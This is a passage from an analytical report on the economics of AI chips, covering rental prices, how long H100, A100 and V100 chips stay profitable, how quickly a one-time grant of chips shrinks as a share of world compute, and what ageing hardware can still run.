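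SemiAnalysis concluded in spring 2026 that rents were more likely to rise than fall. The firm discloses that it arranges some rentals itself, but its forecast was right for at least several months. B200 rents for immediate use were 28% higher in November than in May, according to the Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, while H100 and A100 rents had clearly risen less.

By late November there were signs that the chip shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had built up within weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. He added that new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia might free more capacity for other customers.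 The recent fall in rental prices is compatible with the half-year rise, and a few weeks are too short to show whether the shortage is over.

### Moving old chips to easier work

The usual argument for a six-year life is that owners can move a chip to less demanding work as it ages. SiliconANGLE divides the six years into three two-year stages. The chip first trains large models, then answers users' requests in real time, and finally does batch work, such as overnight data analysis, where nobody is waiting for the result. Many of the companies SiliconANGLE covers also sponsor it. Even so, it expects the big clouds to settle on five years because Nvidia now releases chips so quickly.

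Large owners keep old chips busy. Alpine Macro's analysts say that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. Google has a huge amount of varied work for them and writes its own software, advantages that a small owner lacks.

Older chips move to work that doesn't need the memory and connections they lack, but they don't always move from training to answering requests. SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that H100s could still offer the best value for some training, while the newest systems were best suited to answering requests with the largest models.

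Ornn's estimates suggest that the cheapest chip to rent depends on the model it runs. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses only a small part of its network for each token (a piece of a word), an A100 in constant use produced a million tokens for $0.12 of rent, against $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. With Llama-2-70B, which uses the whole network for each token, the B200 was cheapest at $0.16 and the A100 cost about $0.28. The gpt-oss-120b figures combine tests by different people with different software, so the comparison is rough. The estimates also measure cost to a customer at current rents, so the A100 looks cheap partly because its owner charges so little for it.

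### Why a used card can be cheap while its rent holds up

An A100 rented out constantly at the December rate of $1.35 an hour earns $1,900, the second-hand price of the 40-gigabyte card, in 59 days. A used A100 with more memory costs about six months' rent, and a used H100 costs about 11 months' rent at the one-year contract rate. If a buyer could simply plug in a used card and collect the market rent, other buyers would soon bid the price up.

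Someone who buys a used chip cannot earn the rental price just by owning it, because customers pay that price for a chip that is already running. A used H100 still needs power, cooling, networking and people who know how to run it, according to Princeton CITP. The version of the A100 in Ornn's index also fits only into servers built for it. Most organisations that have all this are cloud companies with old chips of their own, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies as the likely sellers. The owner of an uninstalled card earns no rent, even when a shortage of power and space lets the owners of working data centres charge more.

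Resale prices also depend on a longer period than rents do, because a buyer pays for a chip's expected income, after costs, over all its remaining years. The market expects that income to shrink. In August 2026, Ornn estimated that the hourly rent on a five-year H100 contract was 60% of the hourly rent on a one-month contract. Its figures imply that an H100 will earn about 47% of the one-month rent in the last two of those five years, when the model will be seven to nine years old. The implied figure for the A100 is 74%, perhaps because its rent had less room to fall. These are analysts' estimates, not prices at which anyone has offered to trade.

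Contracts for whole data centres show a similar pattern. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what builders earn per megawatt of capacity. Customers who committed for three to six months paid about $40 million a year, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year. The building and its chips cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years, so the cheapest five-year contracts might not cover them, even before electricity. Owners accept some of this discount because a long contract gives them certainty and helps them borrow, but they would hardly accept less than half of today's rents if they expected those rents to last.

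Because of this gap, the value of a grant of chips depends on whether they come with a place to run. A town that receives 100 loose H100s and can't house them gets their resale value. If the chips are in a working data centre, with the right to stay there, the town gets the rent less the running costs.

### Which of the Princeton predictions held

Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, made the most detailed case for short chip lives. In *Lifespan of AI Chips* (October 2025), he argued that chips have a useful life of one to three years, at most about half what companies assume in their accounts. If Microsoft spends $40 billion on computing hardware that lasts three years, the true cost is about $13 billion a year, but by spreading the cost over six years it reports only about half that. Kshirsagar argued that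 this could harm competition, because large companies could use the lower reported cost to sell AI services cheaply until their customers were locked in.

Part of his evidence for the short life was weak, because it came from the unnamed Google specialist's remark about GPUs failing within three years, for which Goedecke found no data. He also pointed out that Blackwell chips answer requests four to five times as fast as H100s, so he concluded that a three-year-old chip becomes obsolete even if it still works. That was a reasonable expectation in 2025, and many investors shared it.

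In December he replied to Nvidia's claim that there are new buyers for old chips. He predicted that too few people would buy used chips, that each new generation would lower the prices they paid, and that H100s in data centres short of power would become "untenable at any rental price" once Blackwell chips were plentiful.

The prediction about rents has failed so far. Blackwell chips already dominated Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025, and H100 rents then rose for months. By September 2026, the four-year-old H100 earned more than it had at three. He probably also underestimated the margin at the start. He wrote that rents of $2.10 for an H100 covered running costs and a small margin, but an H100 draws about 700 watts. Even if cooling and the rest of the server double that, electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs 14 cents an hour. Staff, space and networking add to this, but they are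 unlikely to take up most of the other $1.96.

He was more accurate about resale. Used H100s sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that National Law Review cites, although other figures from early 2026 are somewhat above half. The A100's resale price had collapsed while its rent was rising, which fits his explanation that a chip is of little use without a data centre.

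Nobody has yet tested his warning about a glut. He argued that when new chips arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones, prices collapse rather than fall gradually, as used Tesla prices did when Tesla cut the price of its new cars. He also thought that newcomers who bought three-year-old chips in such a collapse could not compete with companies running the latest ones. If he is right, a crash would make it cheap to spread ownership of chips more widely, but only when the chips earned least.

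### An old chip at work may not have repaid its cost

Evidence that old chips are busy addresses only part of Burry's criticism. The purchase price is already spent, so it makes sense for an owner to keep a chip running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. A chip can do this for years without ever earning back its purchase price.

Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $9,000 a year after running costs for five years and is then worthless. With a five-year accounting life, the owner reports $8,000 of depreciation and $1,000 of profit every year. But if the owner could have earned 10% a year on the money elsewhere, the five payments were worth only about $34,100 on the day of purchase. The investment therefore lost almost $6,000 in present value, even though the chip ran for its full life and the accounts were correct. American rules would not have required a write-down because,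 as Rajgopal explains, the test compares a machine's value in the accounts with its expected future earnings before any allowance for interest, and here those earnings were $45,000.

Rajgopal, who writes about corporate accounts, applied this reasoning to Meta in November 2026. He reconstructed the company's fleet of AI chips from public information and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. Meta suited the exercise because it had disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals had, and because it did not rent computing power to outsiders, which made its accounts easier to read. But Meta uses most of its chips to choose advertisements and posts for its own services, so no market price records what they earn. Outsiders can estimate the chips' age, but they have to rely on Meta for the earnings.

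Rajgopal also argues that a company that replaces its chips quickly has not shown that the old ones were worthless, since it may have needed their space and power for something better. And a company whose old chips all still work may have to spend heavily on new ones just to keep up with its competitors. He would like companies to publish a table of their fleets that investors could check. A public scheme for spreading ownership could publish one from the start, recording what each generation of chips cost, what it earned and when it stopped earning.

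### A range for economic life

A planner could reasonably assume that a data-centre chip earns more than it costs to run until five to eight years after its model's launch. The A100 was still in strong demand after six years, Azure rented out V100s for about seven, and Google's oldest working TPUs are at the top of the range. The low end allows for a glut of new chips. The H100's record is weak evidence of how it would fare in a glut, because chips have been scarce for much of its four years.

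The years are counted from the model's launch, not from the day an owner receives the chip, because a chip bought late competes with the same newer models as one bought early. The town that received H100s at the end of 2025 did so more than three years after their launch. On this estimate, it could expect them to earn money for roughly another two to five years, earning less towards the end.

New supply is the biggest threat to that income. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres well into construction and due in 2027. That is over twice the power that all the world's AI chips drew in January 2026. If demand does not keep pace, customers will leave the oldest chips first. Old chips would stay in use longer if those data centres were delayed, if memory ran short again, or if more open models that run well on them were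 released.

An owner's circumstances can lengthen or shorten a chip's useful life by years. A company whose grid connection is full may do well to replace an H100 that still makes a profit so that a newer chip can use its power. A town with spare power and cheap electricity doesn't have this reason to replace the chip, and can keep it running as long as there is suitable work for it and someone to maintain the software.

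## How fast a one-time grant shrinks, and what it costs to hold a share

A town can run its H100s for years and still end up with almost none of the world's compute, because other owners keep buying more chips. This section gives one formula for how fast the town's share shrinks and another for the yearly spending needed to maintain it. The formulas and their results are original calculations, but the growth rates, failure rates and prices they use are other people's estimates.

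### The share left after t years

Suppose an owner receives a share s(0) of the world's compute and never buys another chip. Each year a fraction f of its chips fails permanently, leaving 1 − f of the capacity. Over the same year the world's working stock grows by a factor G, which is 3 if the stock triples and 1 if it stays the same size. The share is the owner's capacity divided by the world's, so each year multiplies it by (1 − f)/G. After t years the owner has

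s(t) = s(0) × ((1 − f) / G)^t

Chip prices do not appear in the formula, because obsolescence makes the owner poorer without changing the share.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and the failure records support values of f between 1% and 9%. With G = 3, a 1% share falls to about 0.036% in three years if 1% of the chips fail each year, and to about 0.028% if 9% do. The owner of an excellent data centre would lose 96% of its share, and the owner of a hot, badly run one would lose 97%. Slower growth makes a much bigger difference than better cooling:

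| Yearly growth of the world's stock (G) | What is left of a 1% share after three years, f = 1% | The same, f = 9% | Time for a share to halve, f = 1% | Share left after two years if the grant was every chip in the world, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.036% | 0.028% | 7.5 months | 11% |
| 2.5 | 0.062% | 0.048% | 9 months | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.29% | 0.22% | 20 months | 44% |
| 1.1 | 0.73% | 0.57% | 6.6 years | 81% |

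The last column shows an extreme case in which every AI chip on Earth is given away. At the 2025 pace, the recipients would hold only 11% of the world's compute two years later, and buyers of new chips would hold the other 89%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* similarly notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total stock even if chips lasted forever.

The share shrinks at a yearly logarithmic rate of ln G − ln(1 − f), where ln G is the loss from growth in the world's stock of chips and −ln(1 − f) is the loss from wear. When G is 3, the growth term is 1.10 and the wear term is between 0.01 and 0.09, so growth causes more than nine-tenths of the loss. When G is 1.1, the growth term is only 0.095, about the same as the wear term for an owner who loses 9% of its chips a year. Good maintenance therefore makes much difference to an owner's share only when the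 world's stock of chips is growing slowly.

### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the newest growth figure, 2.5-fold a year. That figure is for quarterly sales, whereas G is the growth of the whole stock. The two are equal only if sales have grown at a steady rate for a long time, but in 2023 sales grew roughly sixfold. Changes in sales growth affect the stock's growth with a delay.

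The 2025 figures give a rough value of G for 2026. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. Sales 2.5 times as large would add 33 million in 2026 and bring the stock to about 53 million, so G would be about 2.7. This agrees with two other estimates. In May, Epoch AI expected the stock to grow two- to threefold in 2026, since the hyperscalers were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of its recent findings, gives 2.6-fold growth in compute over one year. With G = 2.7, a 1% share falls to about 0.05% in three years.

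Some evidence points to a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI found that it was not statistically significant. The slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. There was no such lull at Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before and a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

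Forecasts have tended to be too low. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The stock was already slightly ahead of that forecast after nine months and is probably well ahead of it now. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The choice among these figures matters little for designing a grant, because even at Dean's pace a 1% share falls to 0.085% after three years.

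All these estimates count every chip sold, including those that have since failed or gone out of use. Epoch AI considers the effect negligible while growth is so fast. If 9% of existing chips failed in a year when total sales to date tripled, the working stock would still grow about 2.9-fold.

The choice of unit has a larger effect. If the world's capacity for running AI agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, an owner who started with 1% would have about 0.01% after three years. However, one year of data is too little to establish a trend.

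### What it costs to stand still

Now let the owner buy chips. Suppose it starts the year with 100 units of capacity, one of them fails, and the world's stock triples. To keep its share it needs 300 units and has 99, so it must buy 201. Meanwhile chips have become cheaper. If a dollar buys a fraction q more performance than it did a year ago, each unit costs 1/(1 + q) of last year's price. The year's bill, as a fraction of what the holding was worth at last year's prices, is

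(G − 1 + f) / (1 + q)

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance rises 49% a year. At that rate, the 201 new units cost as much as 135 would have cost a year earlier, so the owner has to spend 135% of the value of its holding every year to keep its share.

The other two aims are far cheaper. To keep its capacity, the owner only has to replace the chips that failed, so G is 1 in the formula and the bill is 0.01/1.49, or 0.7%. To keep the money value, it has to make up for both the failure and the price decline. The surviving chips are worth 0.99/1.49, or 66%, of last year's value, so the owner must add 34%. (It would need to add less in a time of scarcity, when old chips hold their price better than the trend implies.)

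Keeping a constant share of the world's compute costs the same as keeping a holding's dollar value constant when G equals 1 + q, or 1.49. The world's stock then grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, so its total dollar value stays the same. In 2025 the stock grew much faster. Capacity tripled while its unit price fell by a third, which about doubled the stock's total value, so an owner would have had to about double the value of its holding to keep its share.

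With G = 3, the holding doubles in value each year, so the bill doubles too. For the town's $2 million of chips, the bills would be $2.7 million in the first year, $5.4 million in the second and $10.9 million in the third. The total would be $19 million, more than nine times the original gift. With G = 1.5, the bill would stay near $700,000 a year, or about $2.1 million in all. With G = 1.1, it would start at about $150,000 and then fall, for a three-year total of less than $350,000.

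These bills cover only the chips. Servers, buildings, network equipment and electricity add to them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's use of electrical power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, so it got about a third more computing from each watt every year. At that rate, an owner that triples its capacity each year needs more than twice as much power each year. A town may have the money for new chips before it can get the grid connection to run them.

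The cost of holding a share depends more on the unevenness of progress than on uncertainty about q. Over Epoch AI's confidence interval for the trend, from 36% to 66%, the cost falls from 148% to 121%. With G = 3, it would be 190% at the 6% yearly gain of 2023 to mid-2024, and about 100% at the doubling that followed. A scheme that has to spend its whole budget by a fixed date each year will sometimes buy just before prices improve.

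An owner whose chips fail at the ordinary rate keeps a 1% share by buying 1% of all new compute. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025, so holding 1% of the world's compute through that year would have cost roughly $2 billion. The five hyperscalers had shares many times larger and bought more than enough new compute to maintain them.

The fast growth that shrinks an old grant also helps owners who start late, because it quickly erodes the advantage of having started early. If the total stock of compute triples each year, an owner who starts with no chips and receives 1% of all new compute would hold 0.67% of the stock after one year and 0.89% after two.

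A fixed yearly budget, however, buys a smaller share each year. A dollar buys 1.49 times as much capacity as it did the year before, but with G = 3 the total stock is three times as large, so the same sum buys about half the share. If a parliament committed $100 million a year to citizens' chips starting in 2026, the 2029 payment would buy about an eighth of the share that the first one did.

### Which total to measure against

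The shares so far have been measured against all AI chips ever sold, but some of those chips are not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that installation takes three to six months. A holding of 200,000 working H100s was therefore 1% of the compute sold but between 1.3% and 1.7% of the compute running. If the purpose is to give people something like the power to strike, running compute is the better measure, because switching off chips halts production only if they were in use. Likewise, a town's own chips should count only once they are working.

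The same holding is a larger share of the compute of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was probably less than half of the running total. Much of the rest went to choosing which advertisements and posts to show, running smaller companies' models, or generating images and video. Two hundred thousand H100s equaled 3.3% of the five developers' compute and 11% of OpenAI's.

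But frontier compute has been growing faster than the world's total. In 2025, OpenAI's compute quadrupled while the world's tripled. Three more years at that pace would shrink a holding from 11% of OpenAI's compute to 0.17%. Spending in 2026 suggests that the rapid growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

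The gap between the two growth rates cannot last, because frontier developers cannot use more compute than exists. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their use can grow only about as fast as the total.

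Using the frontier total alone also has a practical drawback, because compute can move into it by contract. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A chip used to select advertisements today can be used to train a frontier model next month if its owner rents it to a frontier developer. Only the world total includes this reserve of chips that could be switched to frontier work.

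*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of more than 500 large systems from 2019 to 2025. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, the paper found that private owners' share of the computing power rose from 40% to 80%, while the share held by everyone else, including governments and universities, fell from 60% to 20%. If that trend continued while total compute tripled each year, compute outside private hands would grow about 2.5-fold a year, so a grant's share of it would shrink slightly more slowly than its share of the total.

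That would be falsely reassuring, because a government can use chips it doesn't own, either by buying time on private machines or by passing a law that lets it requisition them. For a citizen worried about state power, it is more cautious to measure the holding against all the compute within the state's reach. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. A holding equal to 1% of the world's compute would equal about 1.4% of the compute in the United States but about 10% of the compute in China. The location of the citizens' chips matters too, because a government can seize them as easily as a company's if both are on its territory.

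A scheme could sensibly report the owners' compute as a share of all running compute and as a share of the compute used by the largest developer. The first measures how much of production the owners could withhold, and the second compares them with the rival most likely to dominate them. Guaranteeing either share by law would be risky without an official count. In most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom, so an owner with a legal right to 1% could argue with the government for years about how many chips that is.

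### How long the growth can last

Three things could slow the growth of the stock: a shortage of chips, a shortage of power and a shortage of money.

Almost all advanced AI chips are made by one company in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Supply has been tightest for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and for the fast memory itself. Epoch AI reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. The AI industry can therefore still get more processors by taking factory space from phones and laptops, but it can get more packaging and memory only as fast as suppliers build new plants. If AI's use of logic production doubled each year, it would take up nearly all of the 2025 capacity by 2028.

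Dean forecast from these limits that packaging and memory would hold growth in chip output to 1.65-fold a year until 2027. The work done per unit of chip area would grow 1.35-fold a year, so the compute produced would grow about 2.2-fold a year. After 2027, limits on logic production would slow growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year, and with the same improvement in chips, compute production would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Dean's forecast has been too low so far, so this slowdown may also come later than expected, but it is plausible that packaging and memory will limit growth first and logic production later.

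Power is a slower constraint, because the data centres for the next year or so are already being built. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. More than 24 gigawatts of projects due in 2027 are well under way. An early warning came in the second half of 2025, when the property firm CBRE found that the data-centre capacity under construction in North America had fallen by nearly 6% from a year earlier, the first slowdown in six years. Construction Dive reported that builders were struggling to get power and electrical equipment, and that weak demand was not the cause of the slowdown. Only 1.4% of data-centre space was vacant, a record low.

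Money is likely to set the outer limit on growth. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, which is about 8% of the world's present output and a quarter of America's. No industry could sustain that unless AI made the economy grow much faster. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. A study of Anthropic on the same page found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. These findings are compatible, since lenders may keep funding the companies for some years after their own cash runs short.

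Growth of 2.5-fold or more could plausibly continue through 2027 and perhaps 2028, but it is unlikely to last much beyond 2030 without an economic transformation. Even after spending stopped rising, the stock would keep growing for years. Sales in 2026 will probably exceed all earlier sales combined, so repeating them in 2027 would enlarge the stock by more than 60%. If chips keep improving, the same money will also buy more compute each year.

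The next table shows what happens in three scenarios to a 1% grant made at the end of 2026, when the stock is about 53 million H100-equivalents. In all three, 1% of the owner's chips fail each year.

| From 2027 onwards | Stock growth (G) in 2027 | G in 2029 | Share left at the end of 2029 | Cost of holding the share in 2029, as a percentage of the holding's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of compute keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.06% | 102% |
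| Spending stays at its 2026 level, and price-performance rises 49% a year | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.18% | 42% |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level, and chips stop getting cheaper | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.34% | 29% |

If the spending boom ended abruptly but chips kept improving, the grant would therefore still lose more than four-fifths of its share within three years. G would fall gradually towards 1.49, and the cost of holding the share would fall towards 34% a year, the same as the cost of holding the grant's money value. Slower technical progress protects the share better, but it also takes away the discount on replacements.

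G would fall to 1.1 in 2027 only if compute sales crashed to about 5 million H100-equivalents that year, 84% fewer than in 2026. If sales instead stayed at their 2026 level, G would not reach 1.1 until about 2035, or somewhat earlier as owners retired old chips.

By then, the chips' economic life would matter more than dilution. The formula counts a chip until it fails, but a working chip adds nothing to the share once its owner switches it off at the end of its economic life. With G = 1.1, when the world has nearly stopped buying chips, a share takes 6.6 years to halve. The town's H100s probably had only two to five earning years left when it received them, so they would likely be worn out or idle before dilution had halved the town's share.

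## What an ageing stock of chips can still do

A town that keeps its 100 H100s will own a shrinking share of the world's compute, but its machines may do more useful work every year. New AI models get more out of the same hardware, and many are free to download. Suppose that each year better models and software tripled the number of questions a chip could answer to a given standard, while 5% of the town's chips failed. After three years the town could answer 23 times as many questions as at the start. If the world's total compute grew 2.7-fold a year, the town's share would fall by 96% over the same period. The growth in useful work is the best reply to the claim that a one-time grant decays quickly, but its strength depends on what the owner wanted the chips for.

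### How much more the same chip does each year

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less computation, through better training, smaller models or faster software. Its effect on old chips is hard to measure directly, but prices give a rough idea. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

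The owner of an old chip gets only part of this gain, because some of it comes from newer chips. A dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, and Li's estimates imply that capacity for running AI agents grew about 1.8 times as fast as raw computing power. Dividing 13 by both numbers leaves a gain of about fivefold a year. This is probably still too high, because AI companies also lower prices by cutting their profit margins when competitors catch up. Progress also slows with time. Roodman and Bye find that two years after a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls only 4.7-fold a year. Dividing that by the same two numbers leaves a little under twofold.

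Models of the same size give more direct evidence, because a chip runs them at about the same speed. In Epoch AI's data on small models, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, released in July 2024, scored 26% on GPQA Diamond, about what guessing would achieve. A DeepSeek model of almost the same size scored 61% in May 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the newer model writes out long working before it answers, so a chip gets through fewer questions an hour. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

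Small models have also improved at everyday requests. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared models that run on personal computers with Qwen3-235B, a far larger open model, using real chatbot conversations. The small models' answers were at least as good 28% of the time in April 2024 and 78% of the time by August 2025.

An owner with few users can use spare computing time to run a small model several times on the same problem instead of running a larger model once. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that made eight attempts at a problem matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model that made one, and used less memory, time and energy. The method needs a reliable test to pick out the right attempt, and the experiments covered only short programming tasks.

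### How far behind the owner would be

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their best models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The owner of old chips therefore has to use open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which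 would make the real delay longer.

Two other measures are close to his. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, which means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can.

These delays apply to an owner who can run the largest open-weight models, which need dozens of chips. The delay is longer on a single chip. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. AI Engineer (2026) reports a speaker's forecast that, within about 18 months, a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model as good as GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model. This would have to be a new, more efficient model, because GLM-5.2 would not fit in that much memory.

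Even ordinary processors can run a fairly capable model if nobody is waiting for the answer. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested a medical language model with 27 billion parameters on two old computers whose graphics cards had too little memory for it. A desktop processor from 2022 produced 2.4 tokens a second, and a mobile one from 2018 produced 0.6. The older machine can write about 18,000 tokens in eight hours, which is too slow for conversation but enough to summarise some patient records overnight.

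### A year with 128 second-hand V100s

Cao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on old AI chips. They built a cluster of 128 V100s in 16 servers entirely from used parts, including the motherboards and network cards, and ran it for a year. The parts cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. A new system with eight B200s cost $600,000.

The cluster served two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger one does not fit on a single V100, so Cao and colleagues split its 80 layers across many chips that run in sequence. The first chip runs its layers, passes the result to the second, and starts on another user's request. When enough requests are waiting, every chip stays busy.

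This arrangement needed only about 3 gigabytes a second of traffic between chips, while the links between V100s can carry up to 300. The servers' CPUs also fetched the next piece of data while the GPUs were calculating, so the GPUs didn't have to stop to communicate. The drawback is that each request still has to pass through every stage in turn, so the cluster can serve more people but doesn't answer any one of them sooner.

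Cao and colleagues' figures for throughput per dollar count only the price of the chips for the V100s, $7,680, but the price of the whole system for the B200s. On that basis, the V100s handled 3.2 times as many tokens per dollar with the larger model and long prompts. The table instead uses the full $22,000 price of the V100 cluster, which reduces that ratio to 1.1 times. The last column, also an original calculation, gives the electricity price below which the old cluster costs less per token over five years of constant use.

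| Model and type of work | 128 V100s (tokens per second) | B200s (tokens per second) | V100 throughput per dollar (B200 = 1) | Break-even electricity price (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 223,936 | 62,651 (one chip) | 12.2 | 84 |
| 8B, chatbot conversations | 21,504 | 43,911 (one chip) | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 8B, long answers | 8,128 | 26,037 (one chip) | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 70B, long prompts | 1,512 | 37,045 (eight chips) | 1.1 | 0.6 |
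| 70B, chatbot conversations | 3,520 | 41,857 (eight chips) | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 70B, long answers | 2,536 | 24,695 (eight chips) | 2.8 | 10.5 |

The old cluster is cheaper in three of the six cases at the Chinese industrial price of 5.6 cents, but in only one at the American price of 12 cents, and that case is the least certain. Every result for 128 chips is an exact multiple of the result for a group of 4 or 16, as if separate copies of the model ran side by side without loss. But Cao and colleagues write elsewhere that going from 4 chips to 128 raised the small model's throughput only about 7.6-fold. If so, the whole cluster was slower than a single B200 even with long prompts.

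The energy figures may be too favourable as well. With the larger model and long prompts, the V100s used about 1.7 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, some 40 times as much as the B200s. Even that implies that each V100 drew only about 60 watts before cooling, though the chip is rated at 300. If each drew 240 watts instead, the break-even prices for the larger model would fall to 2.5 cents or less, and ordinary Chinese industrial power would be too expensive.

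V100s are therefore worth running only on very cheap power, such as wind or hydroelectric power that the grid cannot absorb. Light use raises the break-even electricity price, because the purchase price of the new system is spread over fewer tokens. For a cluster that works half the time and draws nothing while idle, the break-even price doubles. A town service that is quiet at night would get some of this benefit, although idle servers do use power. But a buyer who can choose should probably skip the V100, because with the larger model and long prompts, used A100s cost less per token than either V100s or B200s at all the electricity prices that Cao and colleagues tried.

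Clean power greatly reduces the extra carbon dioxide that old chips emit. With the larger model, the V100s on wind power emitted about 17 grams per million tokens, excluding their manufacture, while B200s on average Chinese power emitted 25 grams. But on the same wind power the B200s emitted less than one gram, so running old chips is a poor use of clean electricity that somebody else could have used.

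Reliability was a smaller problem than energy. The cluster had 58 incidents in the year, and a reset fixed 50 of them. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one V100. That is less than 1% of the cluster's 128 V100s, but Cao and colleagues had stress-tested the used chips beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

### Released weights, memory and rivals

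Cao and colleagues recommend their approach for running models rather than training them, because training needs far more traffic between chips. Owners of old chips therefore depend on others to train good models and release the weights.

Those releases could stop. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) explained that companies and governments would be able to run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on their own systems, but only because Moonshot chose to publish it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because somebody has to pay for increasingly expensive training.

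An owner can keep using a downloaded model whatever happens to later releases. If releases ended, the town's AI would stay at its current level, but better models would no longer make up for its ageing hardware. Public bodies could provide some of that improvement by training models themselves. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that a French consortium used about 575,000 H100-hours on a public supercomputer to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The town's 100 chips would need eight months to do the same. A group of towns could train such a model in weeks if their chips were in one place, but the model would be far weaker than Kimi K3.

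Memory limits which released models an owner can use. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 35 H100s. The town's 95 surviving chips could hold two copies, with some room for the extra memory needed to run them. The V100 cluster has 2 terabytes of memory and could not hold even one copy without further compression. If the largest open models doubled in size twice, they would no longer fit on the town's chips, and the town would have to use smaller models that are further behind the frontier.

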